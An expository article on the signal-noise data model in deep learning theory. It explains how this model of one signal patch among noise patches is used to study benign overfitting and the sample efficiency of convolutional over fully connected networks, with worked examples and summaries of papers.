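# The signal-noise data model and the generalisation of convolutional networks

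## Background: networks, overfitting and why the data must be modelled

The signal-noise data model is a simplified stand-in for images that theorists use to prove results about neural networks. Each example is a row of blocks of numbers, called patches. One patch holds a fixed pattern, the signal, multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the example's class, and the other patches hold random noise. This is roughly like a photograph of a cat on a lawn, where the cat determines the label and the lawn is irrelevant. Real photographs are far messier, but the model is simple enough that theorists can calculate how a network changes during training and what it learns.

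Theorists have used the model to study why convolutional networks, which are designed for images, learn from fewer examples than networks without that design. They have also used it to study when a network that reproduces its training data perfectly still predicts well on new data. Both questions come from experiments on real images, but answering them requires artificial data, for reasons explained below.

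### Two-layer networks and gradient descent

An input $x$ consists of $k$ patches $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(k)}$, each a vector of $d$ numbers, and has a label $y$ that is +1 or −1. A two-layer network computes weighted sums of the input, applies a simple nonlinear function $\phi$ (the activation) to each, and adds up the results. The sign of the total is the predicted class. A common activation is ReLU, $\phi(z)=\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. One weighted sum together with its activation is called a hidden unit.

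Networks of this kind differ in which inputs a unit has weights for, and in whether units share them. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, write out the three standard types with $k$ hidden units each:

| Network | Output | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected: each unit has weights for the whole input | $\sum_i \phi(w_i\cdot x)$ | $k^2d$ |
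| Locally connected: each unit has its own weights for one patch | $\sum_i \phi(w_i\cdot x^{(i)})$ | $kd$ |
| Convolutional: all units use the same weights, each on its own patch | $\sum_i \phi(w\cdot x^{(i)})$ | $d$ |

The single vector $w$ in the last row is a filter, and its reuse at every patch is weight sharing. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, cut into 16 squares of 192 numbers each, the three networks have 49,152, 3,072 and 192 weights. Practical convolutional networks slide the filter along so that patches overlap, stack many layers, and use many filters. The theory of signal and noise mostly uses two layers and $m$ filters for each class. Up to a scaling factor, the output is then

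$$f(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi(w_{+,r}\cdot x^{(j)})-\sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi(w_{-,r}\cdot x^{(j)}).$$

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the $n$ training examples. For two classes the usual choice is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-y f(x)})$, averaged over the examples. For a single example, it is about 0.69 when the output is 0, 0.007 when the output has size 5 and the right sign, and 5 when it has size 5 and the wrong sign. The loss never reaches zero, so making an output of the right sign larger always lowers it slightly.

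Gradient descent starts from small random weights $\theta$ and repeats the update $\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a few randomly chosen examples at each step. For a filter of the class +1, one step of gradient descent works out as

$$w \leftarrow w+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,g_i\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi'(w\cdot x_i^{(j)})\,x_i^{(j)},\qquad g_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{y_i f(x_i)}}.$$

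The factor $g_i$ is close to 0 for examples that the network already classifies confidently and close to 1 for those it gets badly wrong. With ReLU, $\phi'$ is 1 for patches that activate the filter and 0 for the rest, so a filter moves by a weighted sum of the training patches that activate it. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (Liang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes this point for the squared loss. The formula does not distinguish a patch containing a cat from a patch of lawn. The filter can grow along a pattern that all images of a class share, and also along the accidental details of one image.

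The training error is the fraction of training examples that the trained network misclassifies. The test error is the fraction it misclassifies among new examples from the same source, and it estimates the probability of a mistake on a new input. A network interpolates when its training error is zero. Statisticians have traditionally expected an interpolating network to overfit, meaning that it has fitted accidents of its training sample and will do badly on new examples.

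### Networks that can memorise, and predict well anyway

In 2016 Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested that expectation in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Then they replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again without retuning. The results below are accuracies in per cent, with no data augmentation and no penalty on the size of the weights.

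| Network | Weights | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional, then fully connected layers) | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |

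Random labels have no relation to the images, so test accuracy is 10%, the same as guessing. The networks still fitted these labels, and they also fitted data in which pure Gaussian noise replaced the images.

This is a problem for the classical explanation of why learning works, which rests on a theorem that if a learner chooses from a limited enough class of functions, training error and test error are close for every function in the class at once. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that if gradient descent could in effect reach only such a class, the training error on random labels would have to be high, because the test error is about 90%. The training error was zero, so the class is not limited, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the 85.75% test accuracy on the true labels either. The two runs used the same network, algorithm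 and settings and differed only in their data, so an explanation that leaves out the data has to predict the same gap between training and test error in both.

The second puzzle in the table is that the small Inception network and the fully connected one both fit the training images perfectly, yet their accuracy on new images differs by 33 percentage points. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) narrowed this gap in *Scaling MLPs*. They trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 for up to 5,000 passes through augmented data and reached 75.4%, against 93.2% for ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network. When they first trained a fully connected network on about 12 million other labelled images and then fine-tuned it, it reached about 95%. So fully connected networks can classify images well when they have enough examples, and the architectures differ mainly in sample complexity, the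 number of examples a method needs to reach a given error. Liang and colleagues still describe it as a mystery how the convolutional architecture interacts with gradient descent to produce solutions that generalise.

### Why counting weights or comparing expressive power fails

The Inception network in the table has about 33 weights per training image and the fully connected one about 35, and both had enough to memorise 50,000 random labels. These figures do not support the usual intuition that a convolutional network has less room to overfit because weight sharing leaves it with fewer weights. Memorisation can be done with far fewer weights than either network has. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n + d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct examples, where $d$ is the number of inputs per example. For CIFAR-10 that is roughly 103,000 weights.

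A sufficiently wide fully connected network can compute any function that a convolutional network can. Given a convolutional network with filter $w$, we can build a fully connected one with $k$ units, where unit $i$ has the weights $w$ on the $d$ numbers of patch $i$ and zero weights everywhere else. Then $w_i\cdot x = w\cdot x^{(i)}$, so the two networks compute the same function. The construction also works when patches overlap. For example, Bachmann and colleagues write a 2-by-2 filter sliding over a 2-by-3 image as a matrix with twelve entries, four of them zero and the other eight repeating the filter's four numbers. The best fully connected network is therefore at least as good as the best convolutional one.

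The same construction makes it impossible to prove that fully connected networks need more examples however one trains them. A learner could train a convolutional network on the data, copy its filter into the weights of a fully connected network as above, and return that network, using exactly as many examples as the convolutional one needed. Lahoti and colleagues conclude more generally that if the algorithm is unrestricted, no lower bound on the examples a fully connected network needs can exceed an upper bound for the convolutional one. Comparing upper bounds for the two networks doesn't help either, because an upper bound only gives a number of examples that is enough, and far fewer might also be enough.

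So the proof has to take the training algorithm into account. In practice, people train fully connected networks by gradient descent from random weights, not by the copying trick, and nothing in that procedure marks out which inputs belong to the same patch. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, turned this observation into a proof by using a symmetry. Rotating all the images, training and test alike, does not change the predictions of a fully connected network trained in this way.

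### What gradient descent does with its freedom

When many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, the algorithm determines which one training finds. Its tendency to end at some of them rather than others is called its implicit bias, because the preference is not written into the loss. For example, in a linear regression with one training input $(1,2)$ and target 5, the weights $(5,0)$, $(3,1)$ and $(1,2)$ all fit exactly. Gradient descent from $(0,0)$ only adds multiples of the input, so it ends at $(1,2)$, the shortest vector that fits. Zhang and colleagues give the same argument for any number of examples.

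When a network whose output scales as a power of its weights is trained to classify with the logistic loss, it tends towards a solution with a large margin, one that keeps the training examples as far from the class boundary as the size of the weights allows. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists this result among the solvable cases in the field. ReLU networks trained with the squared loss are more complicated than linear regression. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) works out the solution for one or two hidden units on high-dimensional data, and it depends on a selection among the training points that doesn't occur in the linear case.

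A separate matter is how far the weights travel. If they stay very close to their initial values $\theta_0$, the network's output is nearly a linear function of the change:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The network then behaves as a linear model whose features, the entries of $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, stay fixed at their random starting values. The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of these features for two inputs, $K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$, and it measures how similar the two inputs are under the linear model. For a single convolutional ReLU filter that starts at $w_0$, the feature vector is the sum of the patches whose inner product with $w_0$ is positive. Training can weight the entries of that sum differently, but it cannot change which patches go into it. Very wide networks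 with the conventional scaling of the initial weights stay in this regime, also called lazy training.

Feature learning occurs when the weights move substantially. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) separates a weak definition, that the tangent kernel changes noticeably during training, from a stricter one, that the kernel becomes better aligned with the task. Work on signal and noise uses the term in roughly the stricter sense, for filters that turn towards directions that matter for the label. A small experiment, which Simon and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, shows the difference between training with and without feature learning. A network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a target network with three. With its output multiplied by 0.1, its weight vectors grew a great deal and gathered around the target's three directions. With the output multiplied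 by 30, the loss still fell but the weight vectors hardly moved. Karkada (2024) explains in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* that in wide networks a single adjustable quantity, the size of the updates to the hidden layers, determines which behaviour occurs.

According to *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), fully connected networks tend to do better on image tasks in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks generally do better with feature learning. A theory that covered only the tangent kernel would therefore leave out the regime in which convolutional networks generally perform better.

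### Why the data must be modelled too

Fixing the algorithm is still not enough, because the solutions it prefers may predict well or badly. Zhang and colleagues noticed this with the shortest-solution rule. When they preprocessed the images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6% even though the length of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that calling the algorithm's preference a preference for simplicity does not explain why simple solutions should predict well. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual solution to its test error without some assumption about the learning problem. This reflects the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that every learning algorithm does badly on some data distribution.

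Convolution also works poorly on some data distributions. Shuffling the pixels of every image in a dataset in the same way does not affect a fully connected network, which has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. It makes a convolutional network perform much worse, because its patches then contain unrelated pixels. The advantage of convolution therefore depends on data in which nearby values are related and the same pattern can appear in different places.

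Even when data suit convolution, details of their distribution can change the size of its advantage, and sometimes reverse it. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, trained a convolutional and a locally connected network to imitate a fixed convolutional one, on Gaussian inputs with $k$ positions and a correlation $c$ between any two of them. The architectures and the rule that generated the labels stayed the same throughout. When $c=0$, the two networks follow the same learning curve, but the convolutional one learns exactly $k$ times faster (in the limit of many numbers per position). When the positions are correlated and the labels are noisy, the final error of the convolutional network grows with $c$. The final error of the locally connected network does not, and it is lower when both networks use the same small learning rate.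 When the learning rate was tuned to the length of training, the locally connected network did better in short runs and the convolutional one did better in long runs.

A theorem about the advantage of convolution therefore needs a stated distribution, and the choice matters. Li and colleagues used Gaussian inputs and a label that depends on whether the first half of the coordinates has a larger sum of squares than the second half. This is enough to prove a separation between the two architectures, but Lahoti and colleagues object that this task looks nothing like an image task. In a photograph, the object that determines the label occupies one region, could equally well have been in another, and is surrounded by irrelevant background. The signal-noise model has these properties.

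## The data model: one signal patch among noise patches

The model starts from a signal vector $\mu$ of $d$ numbers. It stays the same throughout the dataset, and the learner does not know it. Each example then comes from three random choices:

1. Choose the label $y$, +1 or −1, with equal probability.
2. Choose one of the $k$ positions and put the vector $y\mu$ there. This is the signal patch.
3. Fill every other position with $d$ independent Gaussian numbers of mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. These are the noise patches, and $\xi$ stands for the vector in one of them.

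The learner receives the label and all $kd$ numbers, but not the position of the signal. A patch can stand for a square of pixels or for part of the output of an earlier layer. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) give typical sizes in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, cut into 4 by 4 squares, has 256 patches of 48 numbers, and in later layers a patch can easily have a thousand numbers. Overlapping patches also fit the format if we write the shared numbers twice, but then their noise is no longer independent.

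### An example by hand

Take three patches of four numbers, $\mu=(2,0,-1,2)$, which has length 3, and $\sigma=1$. Suppose that the coin gives $y=-1$ and the signal lands in position 2. That patch is $-\mu$, and eight Gaussian draws fill the other two:

$$x^{(1)}=(0.3,-1.1,0.8,0.4),\quad x^{(2)}=(-2,0,1,-2),\quad x^{(3)}=(-0.6,0.2,1.5,-0.9).$$

Nothing in these twelve numbers marks the second patch as the signal. The next example might have label +1, with $(2,0,-1,2)$ in position 3 and fresh random numbers in the other two positions. Because $\pm\mu$ recurs across examples while the noise changes, a learner can find the signal only by comparing examples.

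A filter that already equals $\mu$ has inner products 0.6, −9 and −4.5 with the three patches above. The signal patch gives the largest response in magnitude, but the third patch gives half as much by chance. Chance overlaps of this size are common when $d$ is as small as 4.

### Four versions of the definition

Researchers have changed this recipe in small ways to suit different questions. Four versions matter most for the theorems in later sections.

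*Local Signal Adaptivity* (Karp, Winston and colleagues, 2021) uses the recipe unchanged, with $k$ noise patches and one signal patch. The signal has length 1 and its position is arbitrary. Since the signal patch contains no noise, two examples are enough in principle to identify $\mu$ up to its sign. A learner could compare every patch of one with every patch of the other, and only the two signal patches would match exactly.

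Lahoti and colleagues wanted to count the training examples needed for learning, so they remove this shortcut by adding Gaussian noise to the signal patch as well. With the draws $(0.1,-0.4,0.7,-0.2)$, the second patch above would become $(-1.9,-0.4,1.7,-2.2)$. In their version, the Dynamic Signal Distribution, the signal is equally likely to land in each of the $k$ positions.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, use one signal patch and one noise patch. To simplify the mathematics, they also remove the noise's component along $\mu$. In the example, the third patch has inner product −4.5 with $\mu$, and the squared length of $\mu$ is 9, so the patch's component along $\mu$ is $-0.5\mu=(-1,0,0.5,-1)$. Subtracting it leaves $(0.4,0.2,1.0,0.1)$, which is orthogonal to $\mu$.

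*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) returns to ordinary Gaussian noise and flips each label with probability $p$ after generating the patches. A flip in the example would attach the label +1 to an input whose signal patch still holds $-\mu$. No classifier can then have a test error below $p$, whereas the best possible error in the other two-patch version is zero.

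| Version | Patches | Signal patch | Noise patch | Label | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karp and colleagues | $k+1$ | $y\mu$, with $\mu$ of length 1 | $N(0,\sigma^2 I)$, $\sigma=\log k/\sqrt{k}$ | $y$ | Can a trained convolutional network do what its own tangent kernel cannot? |
| Lahoti and colleagues | $k$ | $y\mu$ plus $N(0,\sigma^2 I)$, with $\mu$ of length 1 | $N(0,\sigma^2 I)$ | $y$ | How many examples do fully connected, locally connected and convolutional networks need? |
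| Cao and colleagues | 2 | $y\mu$ | $N(0,\sigma^2(I-\mu\mu^{\top}/\lVert\mu\rVert^2))$ | $y$ | When does a network that fits its training data perfectly predict well? |
| Kou and colleagues | 2 | $y\mu$ | $N(0,\sigma^2 I)$ | $y$, flipped with probability $p<1/2$ | The same, for the ordinary ReLU activation and partly wrong labels |

Only Lahoti and colleagues compare convolutional networks with fully connected ones. Karp and colleagues compare a convolutional network with its own tangent kernel, which is also convolutional. The two-patch papers study a single convolutional network and compare strong signals with weak ones. Two patches are a poor setting for comparing architectures because the gaps that Lahoti and colleagues prove grow with powers of $k$. For $k=2$, such a gap is a constant factor too small for bounds of this kind to establish.

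### Signal-to-noise ratio, and noise in many dimensions

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the length of the signal with the typical length of a noise patch:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sigma\sqrt{d}}.$$

In the hand-made example it is $3/(1\cdot\sqrt4)=1.5$. The denominator comes from a short calculation. The squared length of $\xi$ is the sum of the squares of its $d$ entries, each of which has mean $\sigma^2$, so the sum has mean $\sigma^2 d$. Its standard deviation is $\sigma^2\sqrt{2d}$, which is a fraction $\sqrt{2/d}$ of the mean. For $d=4$ that fraction is 71%, and the two noise patches above have lengths 1.45 and 1.86 where the formula gives 2. For $d=10{,}000$ it is 1.4%, and almost every noise patch has a length within 2% of $100\sigma$. (Removing the direction of $\mu$ changes the mean to $\sigma^2(d-1)$, a negligible difference when $d$ is large.)

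When $d$ is large, the noise vectors $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ of two different examples are nearly orthogonal. Their inner product $\xi_1\cdot\xi_2$ is a sum of $d$ products, each with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma^2$. The positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the sum typically has size $\sigma^2\sqrt d$. Dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths, about $\sigma^2 d$, gives a cosine of size about $1/\sqrt d$. For $d=10{,}000$ that is 0.01, so the angle is about half a degree from a right angle.

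The proofs need this to hold for all pairs of training examples at once. Cao and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every squared length lies between $\sigma^2d/2$ and $3\sigma^2d/2$, and every inner product between different noise vectors is at most

$$2\sigma^2\sqrt{d\log(4n^2/\delta)}.$$

With $n=100$ examples, $d=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound on the inner products is about $780\sigma^2$, or 8% of a typical squared length.

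Near-orthogonality makes it easy to memorise. Consider the vector

$$v=\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\frac{\xi_i}{\lVert\xi_i\rVert^2}.$$

The inner product of $v$ with the noise of the first training example is $y_1$ plus $n-1$ terms of random sign, each of size about $1/\sqrt d$. These terms add up to about $\sqrt{n/d}$, which is 0.1 for the numbers above. So the sign of $v\cdot\xi_i$ matches the label of every training example, although $v$ contains no information about the signal. On a new example, $v\cdot\xi$ is also about 0.1 in size, but its sign is unrelated to the label, so the prediction is right only about half the time. The training data in the two-patch model can therefore be fitted through either the signal or the noise, but only fitting the signal works on new examples. Cao and colleagues give this as their reason for using the model to study overfitting.

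During training, the coefficients of the noise vectors depend on the data, so the small terms may stop cancelling. Cao and colleagues allow for the worst case, in which the interference is $n$ times the largest single term, or roughly $n/\sqrt d$ up to logarithms. This is small only if $d$ is much larger than $n^2$, so Kou and colleagues assume that $d$ exceeds $n^2$ times logarithmic factors, along with a second condition involving the signal. The earlier theorem of Cao and colleagues requires a much larger $d$, about $m^4n^4$ when the activation is $\max(0,z)^3$.

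The SNR compares the signal with a single noise patch, but the number of noise patches $k$ also matters. This explains the noise level $\sigma=\log k/\sqrt k$ in the version of Karp and colleagues, which is high enough that adding up all the patches fails but low enough that a threshold works. Suppose we know $\mu$ and add up $\mu\cdot x^{(j)}$ over all the patches. The signal contributes $y=\pm1$, and the $k$ noise patches together contribute Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt k=\log k$. For $k=10{,}000$ that is 9.2, so the sum has the wrong sign 46% of the time, and the error approaches 50% as $k$ grows. But the response of a single noise patch has a standard deviation of only 0.09, and even the largest of the 10,000 almost never reaches 0.5 in absolute value. A classifier that discards responses smaller than this before adding up the rest is therefore almost always right.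 This difference hardly depends on the SNR, which is exactly 1 when $\sigma^2=1/d$, the case in which Karp and colleagues prove that the tangent kernel does badly.

### Where the model came from

Yu, Zhang and Zhu (2019) used data with a decisive pattern among irrelevant patches in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Nonlinear Convolutional Neural Networks*. They wanted to know what convolutional filters learn during training, and thought the usual assumption of purely Gaussian inputs was unrealistic. In their data, a positive example contains one fixed unit-length pattern, a negative example contains another, and the remaining patches are random unit vectors orthogonal to both patterns. They also used more image-like data, grids of nine small handwritten digits in which a 1 meant "positive" and a 6 meant "negative". Most of their 200 filters came to look like a 1 or a 6.

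A second version of their data lets the irrelevant patches contain a little of the class patterns, up to a length $\epsilon$. They prove that when the two patterns are opposites, no linear classifier can separate the classes once $k\ge 2/\epsilon+1$. But their theorem about training on such data assumes $\epsilon<2^{-2k-1}$, which is incompatible with that condition. With noise that small, adding up the responses always gives the right answer. Karp and colleagues argue that data on which a linear method already succeeds cannot show an advantage over linear methods, and they use a much higher noise level to avoid this problem.

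The idea that two parts of an input compete during training comes from a different line of work. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, asked why networks generalise better when training begins with large steps. Their inputs have two parts of $d$ numbers each, both relevant to the label, and an example may contain either part or both. The first part follows a noisy linear rule, so it takes many examples to learn. The second takes only a few directions, which a linear classifier cannot separate but a network can quickly memorise. In their illustration, 20% of the examples contain only the first part, 20% only the second, and 60% both. A network trained with small steps fits the second part first. It then learns the first part from only the 20% of examples that lack the second, because examples it already classifies confidently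 hardly affect later updates. In the two-patch model, signal and noise compete for the same updates. The simplest network of Li, Wei and Ma has separate weights for the two parts, so it is not convolutional.

Allen-Zhu and Li used a data model with many patches and Gaussian noise to explain why ensembles improve accuracy. Averaging the outputs of ten networks of the same type, trained separately on the same data, raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes) from about 72% to 77%. In their account, each class has several features, such as the wheels and headlights of a car, and each network learns only some of them. Their patches also contain "feature noise", faint traces of features from other classes.

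Zou, Cao and colleagues (2021) reduced the data model to one signal patch and one noise patch in *Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization*. They compared gradient descent with Adam, an algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Their noise patch depends on the label, because it contains a small copy of the signal with the wrong sign. A network that relies on the noise patches therefore learns a rule that is systematically wrong on new data.

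Their noise is also sparse, with only $s\approx\sqrt d/n^2$ random nonzero entries out of $d$. Two such vectors share $s^2/d\approx1/n^4$ nonzero positions on average, and there are about $n^2/2$ pairs of examples, so most likely no two examples share any. The noise vectors are then exactly orthogonal outside the signal coordinate, whereas Gaussian noise vectors are only nearly orthogonal. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025), which uses the same kind of data, proves in a lemma that this holds with probability at least $1-1/n^2$.

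Cao and colleagues replaced the sparse noise with Gaussian noise in all directions except that of $\mu$, dropped the wrong-signed copy, and used the model to study overfitting. Their definition has become the usual one. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025) keeps the same noise and SNR in a study of gradient descent with random noise added for privacy. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, use the definition to study training in which a few randomly chosen labels are flipped at every step. They use two patches, the smallest number, to keep the presentation short, and say that their results extend to more.

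### What changes when the signal stays in one place

A Gaussian mixture is a standard statistical model in which each class forms a cloud of points around its own centre. The signal-noise model turns into one if the signal always occupies the same patch $t$. Lahoti and colleagues call this case the Static Signal Distribution. Let $\mu_t$ be the vector of $kd$ numbers that has $\mu$ in patch $t$ and zeros elsewhere. The inputs of class +1 then scatter around $\mu_t$ with noise $\sigma$ in every direction, and those of class −1 scatter around $-\mu_t$. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at a point $x$ is

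$$\log\frac{p(x\mid +1)}{p(x\mid -1)}=\frac{2\,\mu_t\cdot x}{\sigma^2}=\frac{2\,\mu\cdot x^{(t)}}{\sigma^2}.$$

So the best possible classifier is linear. It takes the sign of $\mu\cdot x^{(t)}$ and ignores every other patch.

Many papers on overfitting use a mixture in which signal and noise occupy the same coordinates, so that an input is $y\mu+\xi$. A filter $w$ responds to this mixture with $\phi(y\,w\cdot\mu+w\cdot\xi)$, but to the two-patch input with $\phi(y\,w\cdot\mu)+\phi(w\cdot\xi)$, even when the signal is always in the first patch. Suppose $y\,w\cdot\mu=1$, $w\cdot\xi=0.3$ and the activation is $\max(0,z)^3$. The mixture gives $1.3^3\approx2.2$, to which both parts contribute heavily. The two patches give $1+0.027$, nearly all of it from the signal. With separate patches, the activation amplifies whichever part the filter already matches better. Kou and colleagues contrast their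 theorem with a 2022 result by Frei and colleagues, which concerns fully connected networks with a smoothed activation on mixture data, so the two results differ in both data and network.

A convolutional network that sums its responses over all patches is unaffected by whether the signal moves, because swapping two patches leaves the sum unchanged. Cao and colleagues can therefore write their network's output as a signal term plus a noise term without specifying which patch holds the signal. Movement matters a great deal for a locally connected or fully connected network. When the signal stays in patch $t$, only the weights on that patch have to learn anything, but when it moves, the network has to learn $\mu$ separately in each of the $k$ positions, and only about one example in $k$ helps with any given position.

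Movement also changes which classifier is best, though hardly at all with two patches. In the version of Cao and colleagues the noise is orthogonal to $\mu$, so $\mu\cdot x^{(1)}+\mu\cdot x^{(2)}$ equals $y\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ exactly, and a linear classifier never errs wherever the signal sits. The only difficulty is to find $\mu$. With many patches and ordinary Gaussian noise, each class consists of $k$ clouds, one for every position. For the distribution of Lahoti and colleagues, where all positions are equally likely, summing the $k$ densities and comparing the classes gives the best prediction as the sign of

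$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sinh\!\left(\frac{\mu\cdot x^{(i)}}{\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sinh(z)=\tfrac12\left(e^{z}-e^{-z}\right).$$

The function sinh grows exponentially, so one large response outweighs many small ones. For example, five patches with responses 1.0, −0.2, −0.5, −0.1 and −0.4 have a plain sum of −0.2, which gives the wrong class. If each response is divided by $\sigma^2$ before sinh is applied, with $\sigma=0.3$, the first patch contributes about +33,000 and the other four together about −180.

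This best classifier is itself a two-layer convolutional network with a single filter $\mu$ and sinh activation. Karp et al. and Lahoti et al. use an activation that is easier to train and has a similar effect. It is zero for responses between $-b$ and $b$ and grows linearly beyond them, and the network learns the threshold $b$ together with the filter.

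## Finding the signal: trained filters against fixed features

Karp and colleagues used the many-patch model to compare a convolutional network that learns its filter with the same network's tangent kernel, whose features stay at their random starting values. They proved that the trained network learns to pick out the signal patch in each new image and ignore the rest, which they call local signal adaptivity. A kernel with only a few filters cannot do this. In most earlier comparisons, the label depends on a few hidden directions of the input, and the network does better because it finds them. In the signal-noise model, a learner that already knows $\mu$ still has to work out which patch of each image contains it.

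### Why adding up the responses fails

The simplest convolutional classifier has no activation function and takes the sign of $\sum_j w\cdot x^{(j)}$. As explained earlier, at the noise level of Karp and colleagues this fails even with the ideal filter $w=\mu$, because the summed noise exceeds the signal. With $k=1000$ noise patches, $\sigma$ is about 0.22 and the summed noise has a standard deviation of about 6.9, against a signal of size 1, so the sum has the wrong sign for about 44% of examples. (Karp and colleagues put the error at 49% or more, which is true only when $k$ exceeds about $2\times10^{17}$.)

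A classifier that ignores every response smaller than 0.9 in absolute value misclassifies about 0.2% of examples, mostly those in which a noise response larger than 1 in absolute value has the wrong sign.

The same difficulty affects other architectures. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) studies attention, the mechanism in transformer networks that gives each part of an input (a token) its own weight. In its data, a positive example has a weak signal in a few of its $L$ tokens, at varying positions, and a negative example is pure noise. Averaging the tokens shrinks the signal by a factor of order $L$ but the noise only by $\sqrt L$. With noise of standard deviation 1, linear classifiers therefore need a signal strength of order $\sqrt L$, whereas an attention classifier with the best weights needs only order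 $\log L$.

On that scale, the signal of Karp and colleagues has strength $1/\sigma=\sqrt k/\log k$. Summing would need a signal only $\log k$ times stronger, so their noise is close to the smallest amount that makes a linear filter fail. They suggest that more noise could give a stronger separation from linear methods.

### A threshold that the network can learn

The activation that Karp and colleagues use to ignore small responses, with its learned cut-off $b$, is

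$$\phi_b(z)=\max(0,\,z-b)-\max(0,\,-z-b).$$

For $b\ge0$, responses beyond the cut-off shrink towards zero by $b$. Statisticians call this soft thresholding and use it to recover vectors with few nonzero entries. The formula follows the sign convention of Lahoti and colleagues. Karp and colleagues write $b$ with the opposite sign, so their $b$ falls during training when ours rises.

The five earlier responses, 1.0, −0.2, −0.5, −0.1 and −0.4, have a plain sum with the wrong sign. With $b=0.45$ they become 0.55, 0, −0.05, 0 and 0, which sum to 0.5.

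Subtracting $b$ helps even when the cut-off is too low to block all the noise. When $k=1000$, a cut-off of 0.5 lets about 22 noise patches through. A classifier that leaves their responses unchanged misclassifies about 36% of examples. Soft thresholding reduces this to about 14%, because it shrinks the noise responses that get through to less than 0.1 on average but leaves the signal's response at 0.5.

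The full network is $f(x)=\sum_j\phi_b(w\cdot x^{(j)})$, with $d+1$ trainable parameters. When $b=0$, the activation is $\phi_0(z)=z$, so a network initialised at $b=0$ starts as the linear classifier that fails.

### How training finds the filter, then the threshold

Karp and colleagues start $w$ at very small random values and $b$ at zero, and train with SGD on the logistic loss. Every step uses a new batch, large enough that its average gradient is close to the average over all possible examples. The learning rate for $b$ is $1/k$ times the learning rate for $w$, which simplifies the proof.

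At first the filter turns towards the signal. A signal patch $y\mu$ changes the filter by a positive multiple of $y\cdot y\mu=\mu$, so examples of both classes push $w$ the same way. The noise patches would cancel on average if every example influenced the update equally, but examples whose noise has pushed the output towards the wrong class have more influence, and their net effect is to shrink $w$. The push from the signal has constant size, while the shrinking push along $\mu$ is at most of order $|w\cdot\mu|\log^3k$. So $w\cdot\mu$ grows at least until it reaches order $1/\log^4k$, and it never falls far below that level afterwards. The part of $w$ perpendicular to $\mu$ receives only the shrinking push and small sampling errors, so it stays negligible.

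The signal patch also pushes the threshold $b$ down, because a higher threshold reduces the signal's contribution to the output, while the noise patches push it up, because a higher threshold removes noise. While the filter is still small, the noise responses are too weak to matter, so $b$ briefly moves in the wrong direction, below zero. Its small learning rate limits this drop to order $1/k$ of $w\cdot\mu$.

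Once the filter has grown, the thousands of noise patches together have a larger effect on the threshold $b$ than the single signal patch, so $b$ rises. The main difficulty in the proof is showing that $b$ rises for long enough, since a higher threshold blocks more of the noise that raises it. But while the network's error is above 1%, a substantial number of noise patches must still pass the threshold, and these are enough to keep raising $b$.

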